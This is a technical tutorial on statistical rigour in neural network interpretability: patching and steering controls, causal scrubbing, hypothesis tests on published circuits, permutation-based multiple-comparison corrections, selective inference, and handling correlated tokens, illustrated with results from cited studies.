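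## Intervening on internal components with matched controls

An analyst can also intervene inside a network by altering one of its components and measuring the effect on the output. An early dispute about such tests concerned attention mechanisms, which give each word a weight and pass on the weighted average of the words' vectors. In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether a word's weight shows its importance to the prediction. They shuffled the weights among the words of each text in trained recurrent networks. The predictions hardly changed on many tasks, and Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain predictions.

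However, the change may be small because the vectors are nearly interchangeable, since each word's vector in a recurrent network also carries information about its neighbors. For example, if three vectors contribute 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 to the score for "positive", with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average is 1.99. Swapping the first two weights lowers it only to 1.94.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year with two baselines. The first was a network that gave every word the same attention weight. On some datasets it did about as well as a network with learned attention, so those tasks did not need learned attention and could not show whether attention explains anything. The second was the ordinary network retrained from different random seeds, which measured how much attention weights vary between training runs. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights that gave nearly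 the same predictions, but such alternatives are surprising only if they differ from the original weights by more than this variation.

### Four ways to alter a component

The result of an internal test depends heavily on the intervention operator. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on prompts about France and 11 on prompts about Spain, the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the output equals the activation. On a prompt about France, the usual operators have these effects:

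| Operator | New activation | Change in output | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | −9 | Does the output depend on the neuron being active? |
| Mean replacement | 10 | +1 | Does it depend on how the activation varies between prompts? |
| Patching from a prompt about Spain | 11 | +2 | Does it depend on what differs between these two prompts? |
| Steering (here, adding 5) | 14 | +5 | What does a push in this direction cause? |

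Zeroing has the largest effect, but nearly all of it comes from activity that the two countries share. Patching isolates the difference in activity between them. Steering can push the activation well outside its normal range, so it shows what the neuron can cause, which may differ from what it usually does.

Patching needs a control too, because inserting activations from any other run can disturb the output. *What Would Falsify It?* tests whether language models use a misleading hint when they explain their answers. The hint says that an expert chose a particular wrong option, and the researchers then ask the model why it chose that option. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the output by 0.194 on the paper's scale. When the copied activations came from a run whose hint named a different option, the shift was 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore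 came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the hint named. The effect of the claimed variable is the difference between the shifts produced by two donor runs that differ only in that variable.

### Two pathways that do the same job

Removing a component may change nothing because another component does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. The input X is on or off, components A and B both copy X, and the output Y is on if A or B is on.

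| Intervention | Y when X is off | Y when X is on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | On |
| Switch A off | Off | On |
| Switch B off | Off | On |
| Switch both off | Off | Off |
| Switch A on | On | On |
| Switch B on | On | On |

A common faithfulness test keeps the components named in an explanation and zeroes everything else. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough on its own to make Y match X. The explanation "Y depends on A" then passes perfectly, because Y still matches X when B is zeroed. "Y depends on B" passes just as well, and the two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Zeroing A to test whether it is necessary changes nothing, so A looks irrelevant, and the same is true of B.

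Switching on one component at a time reveals both pathways. When X is off, patching either A or B from a run in which X was on turns Y on. The direction of the patch matters because copying "off" into a run where X is on is the same as zeroing. If Y instead required both A and B, switching off either component would change Y but switching on only one would not, so it is worth patching in both directions.

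Mean replacement gives an ambiguous answer here. If X is on half the time, the mean of A is 0.5, a value A never takes. As long as A and B are 0 or 1, a network in which Y turns on when A + B reaches 0.5 behaves exactly like one with a threshold of 1. But with A fixed at 0.5, Y is always on in the first network and still matches X in the second.

Large networks have redundant components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which other parts of a language model compensated for a removed component, so a small effect from removal is weak evidence that the component was unused. Patching can cause the opposite error, making a component look important by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. If a backup takes over only in some contexts, the analyst may not know in advance which intervention would reveal it.

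### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a detailed hypothesis about what each part of a network computes. If the hypothesis is that a component only detects whether a sentence is a question, its activation on one question should be interchangeable with its activation on another. The analyst makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits and measures how well the network still performs. A component that is supposed to be irrelevant can receive its activation from a randomly chosen input.

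*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) explains why the method uses activations from randomly chosen inputs rather than zeros or means. One example is a network with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off. The network normally relies on modules 1 and 2 but has learned to use module 3 when module 2 is off. Zeroing module 2 therefore triggers module 3, and module 2 appears irrelevant. An activation from another input does not resemble a switched-off module, so module 3 stays off and performance falls.

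Mean replacement can also make an irrelevant module appear to matter. Suppose the module happens to raise the network's numerical predictions when its activation is exactly average. Mean replacement then worsens predictions on data where they are already too high, which makes the module look useful, and improves them on data where they are too low.

The method's usual score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

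score = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_original is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. If these are 1.0, 1.8 and 5.0, the score is (5.0 − 1.8)/(5.0 − 1.0), or 80 percent.

The method's creators warn that it may fail to reject a false hypothesis. For example, errors can cancel out because the score compares average losses. If the swaps raise the loss by 0.2 on half the inputs and lower it by 0.2 on the rest, the score is 100 percent even though every prediction has changed. The creators chose averages because reproducing the full distribution of outputs would also require explaining the network's noise. A score of 80 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing what a random hypothesis of the same size would score.

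### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, provide such random comparisons for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly performs a particular task, described here as a set of connections, or edges, between components. They tested six. Two were synthetic, in networks that a program had built to perform a known computation. Researchers had found the other four in trained language models:

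- the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence;
- the indirect object circuit, which completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went for a walk, and John gave an apple to" with "Mary";
- the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73;
- the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

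Three of the tests are strict. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the test does *not* reject that hypothesis.

The equivalence test's null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often, with the circuit winning between 40 and 60 percent of the time. The test uses no random circuits. It counts wins and ignores their size, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the full model fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass.

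**Independence.** The null hypothesis is that the model's score with the circuit removed is independent of the full model's score on the same prompt. Shuffling the pairing between the two sets of scores gives the null distribution. A rejection suggests that some of the mechanism lies outside the circuit, but it can also have other causes. For example, a general preference for the name "Mary" could raise both scores on the same prompts.

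The null hypothesis of the **minimality** test is that every edge in the circuit matters. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. An edge is unnecessary unless removing it has a larger effect than more than 90 percent of these removals. The test divides the significance threshold by the number of edges.

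A circuit passes either of two more flexible tests only if the null hypothesis is rejected. The sufficiency test compares how closely the circuit and random circuits match the full model's behavior, and its null hypothesis is that the circuit does better than fewer than 90 percent of them. The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing each circuit, and its null hypothesis is that removing the candidate is worse than removing a random circuit in at most 90 percent of cases. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths between input and output until it reached a chosen size. With 100 random circuits and a significance threshold of 0.05, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them.

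For partial necessity, they drew random circuits of the candidate's size either from the rest of the model or from the whole model, which can include parts of the candidate. The results were:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Necessity, compared with the rest of the model | Necessity, compared with the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
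| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

(The caption of the paper's table for the strict tests reverses the meaning of its marks, but the text supports this reading.)

In the sufficiency test, the indirect object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30 percent. The published circuits are far better than chance, although none is a complete account of its task. The random circuits are fairly easy to beat, since researchers had selected the published ones for their performance.

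Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than passing a flexible one, because a strict test with too few prompts rarely rejects anything and so would pass a poor circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. The failures are more informative. They could remove about half the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about 20 percent from the indirect object circuit, without making either less faithful.

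The results also depended on the choice of operator. The main experiments patched missing edges with activations from an altered prompt, such as one with 1901 in place of 1973. For the indirect object and greater-than tasks, patching the circuit's edges changed the model's behavior more than patching every edge in the model. Zeroing did not produce this effect. One possible reason is that a fully patched model answers the altered prompt, while a partly patched one mixes activations from two prompts and can give an output that suits neither. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

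### A feature's label and its effect

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder's feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested whether such labels also describe what the features cause. They collected 100 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to each of 20 open-ended prompts, such as a question about what fascinates it, and 20 practical ones, such as a request for a recipe. Most answers to the open-ended prompts contained philosophical words such as "consciousness" and "existence".

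For each feature, they compared its average activation in 1,633 of these philosophical answers with its average in 1,994 practical ones. The largest difference for any feature was 31.55. They then shuffled the answers among the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These null values averaged 1.43, and 95 percent of them lay between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

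This is strong evidence that some features are more active in philosophical answers than in recipes. That was to be expected, because the texts are about different things. The shuffle cannot show what any feature does to the output. Which feature counts as most important also depends on the measure. The feature with the difference of 31.55 ranked only 15th on the paper's main scale, while the top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87.

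Steering tests the causal claim. One feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described its effect, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. The researchers tried this on eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 answers to each:

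| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the intervention was positive or negative. At +500, the model often wrote about being deep in contemplation instead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is active, while the feature's direction affects the style of the answer more broadly.

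Steering also damaged the text, which complicates this result. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for repetitive wording, compared with 89 without steering. Some disclaimers may have disappeared simply because the model was repeating itself. An ordinary detector for repeated single words found no problem, so researchers who relied on it in a steering study could mistake damaged text for a change of style.

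A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner evidence. Suppressing the feature by subtracting 200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 percent of answers and raised the use of a collective "we" from 5.6 to 100 percent. The text was almost as varied as usual. But given the label, we would expect suppression to reduce disclaimers, so this result adds to the label more than it contradicts it. A search through 50 Qwen features found one more candidate for such a switch, but the researchers rejected it after reading the answers, so we don't know how often labels mislead in this way.

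Steering several features together tests for redundancy. Subtracting 500 along any one of three features (philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder) left Qwen's recipes and repair instructions intact. Subtracting along all three at once produced text laid out like a recipe but filled with meaningless codes. This resembles the two-pathway network, where removing either component alone has no effect.

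However, the joint change was also larger. Three perpendicular steps of equal length add up to 1.73 (√3) times the length of one step. These directions overlap slightly, so their sum was 1.91 times as long as one step, for a total change of about 955. When the researchers subtracted 1,000 along the philosophy feature alone, 1 of 90 answers contained the codes, compared with 7 of 72 for the joint change. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering one feature at the matching size damaged 12.5 percent of practical answers, compared with 20.8 percent for the joint change, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The Llama result gives little reason to think that anything besides size matters, and the evidence for redundancy in Qwen comes from only a few answers.

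### Random directions as controls

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network, so the natural control for steering is a random direction of the same size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 50 such directions for Qwen. The meaningless codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers (0.25 percent), compared with 9.7 percent for the three features together. They also tried five other sets of three features that were active in practical answers, and none of the 360 resulting answers contained the codes.

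This comparison favors the joint change because the detector searches for codes such as "Vc. 100+", the kind of text that the joint change produced. A general check for broken text flagged 8.5 percent of answers under random directions and only 4.2 percent under the joint change. The control therefore shows that the three features cause a distinctive kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage than random directions do.

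The evidence from Gemma is stronger because that comparison used the general check. Adding three features together broke 58.3 percent of practical answers, compared with 1.7 percent for random directions of the same size. But the experiment used only five random directions, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/6.

Even a random direction of the right size may be a poor match, because activations vary far more along some directions than others and a direction chosen uniformly at random doesn't reflect this. *What Would Falsify It?* uses two nulls that match more closely. One is a direction matched to the covariance of the real activations, and the other is a shuffled-label direction, refitted after scrambling which option each hint named.

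The two controls led to different conclusions for Llama-3.2-3B. The fitted direction accurately reconstructed how the activations changed when the hint named another option (R-squared of 0.955). Erasing the activations' component along this direction moved the model's next-word probabilities only 0.28 percent as far as changing the hint did. This effect was clearly above zero and exceeded that of the covariance-matched direction in all three runs, but the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of it. The paper had set a limit of 50 percent in advance, so it counts the result as a failure to show that the explanation uses the hint.

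The shuffled-label direction may preserve too much of the information under test. The fitting procedure combines differences between activations under two hints, and shuffling the labels changes only how it combines them. With an R-squared of 0.955, these differences consist almost entirely of information about the options. The shuffled direction is therefore a mixture of real option differences, and erasing it can remove some of the information under test. The result shows that the effect is not specific to the direction for one pair of options, but it is weaker evidence that the fitting procedure creates the effect without any information from the hint.

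Directions of equal length can also cause edits of very different sizes. If an activation vector is (6, 2), erasing its component along the first axis removes 6, and erasing its component along the second removes 2. The researchers therefore measured the size of the edits. For Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled-label edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so that comparison was fair. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the paper's test when the researchers replaced the component instead of erasing it. But the real edits were about three times as large as the shuffled-label edits and 12 times as large as the covariance-matched ones, so edit size alone could explain the difference, without the hint playing any role.

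### Matched features in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a language model's internal features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. A graph can contain thousands of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups them automatically by how they respond to related prompts. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the groups have labels such as "Texas", "capital" and "Say (Austin)".

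To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state in Gemma-2-2B, amplified the groups for another, and checked whether the model now named the second state's capital. Each random control set had the same number of features in the same layers, drawn from outside all the labeled groups. They searched for the best strength and combination of features for both the labeled groups and the controls, so tuning did not favor the labeled groups. They repeated the test on three other topics.

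| Topic | Pairs tested | Successful swaps, labeled groups | Successful swaps, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Labeled features might outperform controls simply because they have more influence on the output. To test this, a further control used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labeled groups. Swaps with these features succeeded only 4.2 percent of the time for state capitals and 4.4 percent for authors.

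The test statistic mattered as much as the controls. On three of the four topics, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled ones did, so an analyst who measured only suppression would have concluded that the labels were worthless. Requiring a specific new answer tests the claim much better, because intervening on random features seldom produces the right capital.

The random features are a weaker control than the labels imply, since they come from outside every group and may have little to do with the topic. Amplifying the groups for a third state would be a stricter control, because those features would be equally relevant but have the wrong label. The swaps also provide little evidence about how the model usually reasons. Features in a group such as "Say (Austin)" promote that word directly, so amplifying them can produce "Austin" whether or not the model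 normally identifies Texas first.

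## Correcting for many features, selection and dependent data

If an analyst tests 1,000 features, none of which has any effect, about 50 of them will have p-values below 0.05. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, calculate that the highest of 1,000 independent null scores typically lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, if the scores are normally distributed. A single null feature chosen in advance would score that high only one time in 1,000.

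The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 features, the threshold becomes 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 percent, however the features are related. But the smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.00005 takes at least 19,999 shuffles. With exactly that many, a feature passes only if no shuffle reaches its real score. If each shuffle requires retraining a network, the test needs at least 19,999 training runs.

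### The maximum statistic

Comparing every feature with the highest score in each shuffle gives the same protection with far fewer shuffles:

1. Compute the real scores of all 1,000 features.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving each example's features together, and compute all the scores again.
3. Record only the highest of the 1,000 shuffled scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
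5. For each feature, apply the p-value formula for random shuffles, counting the recorded maxima that are at least as large as the feature's real score.

*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, explains why this works. At least one false positive occurs exactly when the highest null score passes the threshold, so a threshold that the highest null score passes only 5 percent of the time keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 percent. Nineteen shuffles are enough for a p-value of 0.05, and 999 for 0.001, whether there are ten features or a million. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's steering study used this method with 200 shuffles.

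More shuffles make the estimated p-value more precise. If the exact p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and about 0.002 with 9,999. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* cites a recommendation of about 1,000 shuffles. It also cites a comparison of 10 to 10,000 shuffles, in which the high-risk areas of the body stayed largely the same.

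The threshold based on the maximum null score also adjusts for correlation between features. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed scores, it is 3.88 standard deviations, almost the same as Bonferroni's 3.89. If the features instead form 100 groups of ten identical copies, the maximum null score tends to be lower, and the threshold falls to 3.28. The Bonferroni threshold stays at 3.89 because it is still based on 1,000 tests.

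The method requires exchangeable examples and scores on a comparable scale. In the loan-repayment model, the ZIP code column often scores high on random labels, so it would produce many of the maxima. A yes-or-no feature would then have to exceed the ZIP code's null scores as well as its own, as it must in Boruta. To avoid this, the analyst can standardize each feature's scores before taking the maximum, using the mean and standard deviation of that feature's scores across all B + 1 runs.

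As in the label-shuffling test for neural networks, the null scores can also be wrong for a useless feature if the real effects of other features change how its score varies. This can be a problem for an importance score from a retrained model, but not for a simple correlation between one feature and the label.

The correction should cover everything the analyst examined. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a paper about a large brain-imaging collaboration, recommends correcting for the different measurements and hypotheses as well as the different places in the brain. If an analyst computes 1,000 scores in each of 12 layers with three attribution methods, the analyst should put all 36,000 scores on a common scale and then take the maximum across them in each shuffle.

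### Controlling the false discovery rate

An analyst who wants a list of promising features may accept a few false ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits their expected share. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank k with kα/m, where α is the target rate and m the number of tests. It then finds the highest rank that meets its limit and selects every feature up to that rank. For 1,000 features and a target of 5 percent, the limits are:

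| Rank | Highest p-value allowed | Fewest shuffles that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 19,999 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 499 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 99 |

If the 40th smallest p-value is 0.0019 and no later one meets its limit, the procedure selects 40 features. Over repeated use, at most 5 percent of the selected features would be false on average, or about two in a list of 40. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is too large for the limits at ranks 1 to 19, so the procedure selects either at least 20 features or none. It therefore needs fewer shuffles than Bonferroni only when many features have strong effects.

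When no feature has an effect, every selection is false, so the procedure can select any features in at most 5 percent of analyses. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling* gets this wrong. It describes 1,000 tests without any effect in which the procedure finds about 200 results, roughly ten of them false, but the other 190 or so would then have to be real effects.

The limit applies to the list as a whole. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* points out that an analyst cannot conclude that any particular item is significant. Suppose 190 obvious effects in one layer of a network allow ten false ones onto the list. All ten may be in another layer, and then every feature selected in that layer would be false.

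If the tests are neither independent nor positively dependent in the way the procedure requires, a stricter version divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, this sum is 7.49, so a 5 percent target becomes 0.67 percent.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to control the false discovery rate for a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of the language model Pythia-70M. Testing them all with a Bonferroni correction would have required at least 655,359 shuffles. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 film-review sentences and tested which ones carried information about sentiment. Choosing features this way does not bias the test, because it ignores the sentiment labels. With a target rate of 10 percent, the knockoff method selected 129 features,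 of which about 13 should be false.

Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations, since a feature can also fail to be selected because another one carries the same information. The selected features had knockoff statistics averaging 5.4 times the typical size of the others, but part of that gap comes from the selection itself, because the method chose features with high statistics. Even if the statistics were pure normal noise, the top quarter would average about twice the typical size of the rest.

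The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the activations. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, although sparse autoencoder features are often zero. One of the three top-ranked features was active in only 5.2 percent of the sentences.

### Clusters of neighboring pixels

Real effects in images usually cover several adjacent pixels, and testing each pixel separately ignores this. Suppose an analyst has 20 heatmaps from scans of sick patients and 20 from healthy ones. A cluster test compares the two groups at every pixel, keeps the pixels that pass a threshold such as p < 0.001, and joins adjacent ones into clusters. It then repeatedly shuffles whole heatmaps between the groups and records the largest cluster in each shuffle. If that cluster exceeds 25 pixels in only 5 percent of shuffles, a cluster of 60 pixels in the original data is significant and one of 12 is not.

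Here the minimum cluster size comes from the data, whereas many fMRI researchers once used a strict threshold plus a customary minimum size. *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling* describes an alternative measure called cluster mass, which adds up the scores in a cluster and so gives more weight to strong ones.

The analyst must choose the first threshold beforehand, since trying several and keeping the best result is another form of selection. Shuffling whole heatmaps preserves the relationships between pixels. If the analyst smooths the real maps, the shuffled comparison needs the same smoothing. Formulas from random field theory can replace the shuffles, but they add assumptions. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* notes that these formulas cannot handle regions that do not form a regular grid. Features of a sparse autoencoder usually have no natural neighbors,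 so cluster tests do not suit them.

A significant cluster is also little evidence about its individual pixels, because the test supports only the claim that the cluster as a whole is larger than chance would produce. A small but intense spot may therefore fail the test while a large, faint area passes.

### Features chosen for their high scores

If an analyst picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 independent useless features and tests it on the same data as though it were the only candidate, the result will be significant almost every time. The feature's estimated effect will also be too large, because the analyst chose it for its high score.

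The maximum statistic accounts for selection when the only choice is which feature to pick from a fixed list. Real searches often involve more choices, such as which prompts to use, where to set a threshold and which features to combine.

The most direct remedy is to choose features on one part of the data and test them on another. If selection on the first part narrows 1,000 features to ten, the Bonferroni correction on the second part covers only ten tests. The threshold is then 0.005, which 199 shuffles can reach.

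In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts to select features associated with a language model's answers, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each task. They then measured the effects of steering or removing features on 1,755 other prompts. Features selected by a gradient-based estimate of the intervention's effect changed the output more on these new prompts than those selected by correlation, rank tests or probes.

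Fresh data corrects the bias from selection, but the selection criterion may still be poor. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", zeroing the feature that one statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues say they chose this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

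Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, list the drawbacks of splitting data. Each part is smaller, which makes real effects harder to detect, and the examples must be independent draws from the same distribution. Splitting also cannot be used to test an explanation of a single image, because there is no second copy of that image with new noise. And if an analyst keeps changing the selection until the test succeeds, the test data are no longer independent of the selection.

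### Repeating the whole search in every shuffle

When new data are scarce, the analyst can include the search in the null model. For each shuffle of the labels, the analyst reruns every step that used the real labels, then compares the best real result with the best result from each shuffle. This works for any search that a program can rerun, but not for choices the analyst made by browsing examples and following a hunch.

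Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, call this a selection-matched null. They studied attention heads, the separate attention mechanisms that run in parallel in each layer of a language model. Their prompts contained a mix of 200 Bs and Cs and asked Pythia-410M to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how much the model's preference between the words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and searched for the heads responsible.

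The search ranked all 384 heads by their direct contribution to the change, tested the top 192 one at a time and kept the best 48. It then built a set of up to 12 heads by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the set's score. The score combined the results of zeroing the heads, which should remove the effect of the count, and of patching in their average outputs from the other count, which should reproduce it.

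The null distribution came from 99 reruns of the entire search, including the ranking and the patching. Before each rerun, the "high" and "low" labels were swapped with probability 1/2 within each pair of prompts that had the same random ordering but different counts.

Li and colleagues applied the test only where both the selection data and the evaluation data had at least eight different pairs. Each pair doubles the number of ways to assign the labels, so eight pairs allow 2⁸ = 256. Of their four arrangements of the symbols, only the random ordering met this requirement. Placing all the Bs first, for example, gives only one sequence for each count, so running it 96 times does not produce 96 independent examples.

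The heads found with the real labels scored 2.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.55 to 2.80. None of the 99 null searches scored that high, so the p-value was 1/100, the lowest possible. With 99 null searches, the true probability of one reaching 2.69 could still be as high as 3.7 percent.

This result is weaker evidence about the heads than it seems. The score's formula caps it at the size of the count effect in the labeled data, so the real effect must have been at least 2.69. If each of 96 pairs has an effect of about 3, random swaps cancel most of it, leaving an average with a standard deviation of about 0.3. A null search could hardly have reached 2.69 whichever heads it chose. The test shows that the search didn't create the effect from noise, but it mainly confirms that the count influences the model's answer.

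Comparisons with random heads are better evidence about the choice of heads. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Each state's name appeared equally often, so the model could not get the answer by counting words. The model was right 77.2 percent of the time.

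| Eight heads removed | Loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Selected on the report task itself | 15.2 |
| Selected only on symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers | 8.2 |
| Random, with the same number in each layer | 0.8 |

The middle row also benefits from fresh data, because the search for those heads used none of the reports. The figures are five-run averages without confidence intervals, and calculating a p-value would require the result for each random set. The heads' function is also uncertain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may help the model produce the words "yes" and "no" rather than weigh evidence, since both tasks ended in one of those words.

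### Selective inference

Selective inference keeps all the data and corrects the p-value by comparing the result only with chance outcomes in which the analyst would have selected the same feature, rather than with all chance outcomes.

For example, suppose a test statistic has a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and its observed value is 2.5. The ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.012. But if the analyst would have tested the feature only when the statistic exceeded 2, the selective p-value is the probability under the null that the statistic is at least 2.5 given that it exceeds 2, which is 0.0062/0.0228 = 0.27.

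Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, apply this to heatmaps of brain scans. A network highlights a region of a patient's scan, and the test compares the average brightness of that region with the same region in a healthy person's scan. The null hypothesis is that the true averages are equal. The selective p-value is

p = P(|T| ≥ |observed T|, given that the network highlights the same region)

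where T is the difference between the two averages. To compute it, Miwa and colleagues vary T while holding everything else about the two images fixed. They then find every value of T for which the network still highlights exactly the same region. This is feasible because many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their output follows a straight line between certain breakpoints. The suitable values of T form intervals, and the p-value is the share of the normal distribution within them that is at least as far from zero as the observed difference.

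In one scan without a tumor, the ordinary p-value for the highlighted region was 0.00 to two decimals, while the selective p-value was 0.43. In a scan with a tumor, both were 0.00. In simulations with 1,000 pure-noise images at each of four sizes, the selective test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5 percent, and the ordinary test did not. The Bonferroni correction also controlled false positives, but it had to correct for every region the network could have highlighted. Even an image of 64 pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible regions, about 18 billion billion, so Bonferroni detected the fewest real effects.

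The calculation assumes that the noise in every pixel is independent, follows a normal distribution and has the same variance, which the analyst knows or can estimate from other data. In real scans, the noise in neighboring pixels is often correlated. If every pair of pixels in a 100-pixel region has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the region's average is 3.3 times what the method assumes, and the p-value can be far too small.

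The hypothesis is also about the image, so a significant result shows that the highlighted region differs in brightness from the healthy person's, which may reflect ordinary differences in anatomy. It does not show that the network relied on the region.

*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) extends selective inference to attention maps, and *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) extends it to saliency maps for networks that process graphs. The main obstacle is computation. Adding conditions, such as requiring the same internal units to be active, makes the calculation easier and still controls false positives, but it reduces the power to detect real effects. Shiraishi and colleagues instead search step by step, computing upper and lower limits for the p-value at each step. The search can stop as soon as the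 upper limit falls below 0.05 or the lower limit reaches 0.05.

### Tokens from the same response

None of these corrections helps if the analyst treats related observations as independent. Tokens from one response by a language model share a topic, a style and much of their context, and a simple classifier can detect this. A logistic regression trained on layer 10 activations from R1-Qwen-1.5B identified which of 50 responses a token came from with over 90 percent accuracy, and a random forest reached 65 percent, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

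Randomly splitting individual tokens from 50 responses between the training and test data can ruin a probe for whether the model's final answer is correct. Nearly every response then appears in both sets, so the probe can learn to identify each response and its correctness label without finding any general sign of correctness. Assigning whole responses to either the training or the test data prevents this.

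Significance tests have the same weakness. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for how many independent observations n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two of them. If a response has 200 tokens and r is 0.1, the tokens are worth 200/20.9, or about 9.6 independent observations. More tokens barely help, since the number can never exceed 1/r, or ten. Fifty such responses contain 10,000 tokens but are worth only about 480.

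Suppose half of the 50 responses are correct and an attribution score has no relation to correctness. A test that treats the 10,000 tokens as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of 4.6 and gives a p-value below 0.05 about two thirds of the time. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens does not solve this, because it scatters each response's tokens over both groups and makes the null distribution too narrow. The analyst should shuffle whole responses:

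1. Give each response one label, such as "correct" or "incorrect".
2. Average the scores of its tokens, so that each response supplies one number.
3. Compute the difference between the two groups of responses.
4. Shuffle the labels among the responses and compute the difference again.
5. Repeat step 4 and apply the p-value formula.

If the analysis needs individual tokens, as a probe does, the analyst can skip the averaging and give every token the new label of its response. Either way, the number of responses limits how small the p-value can be. With three correct and three incorrect responses, it cannot fall below 0.05, even if each response has 1,000 tokens.

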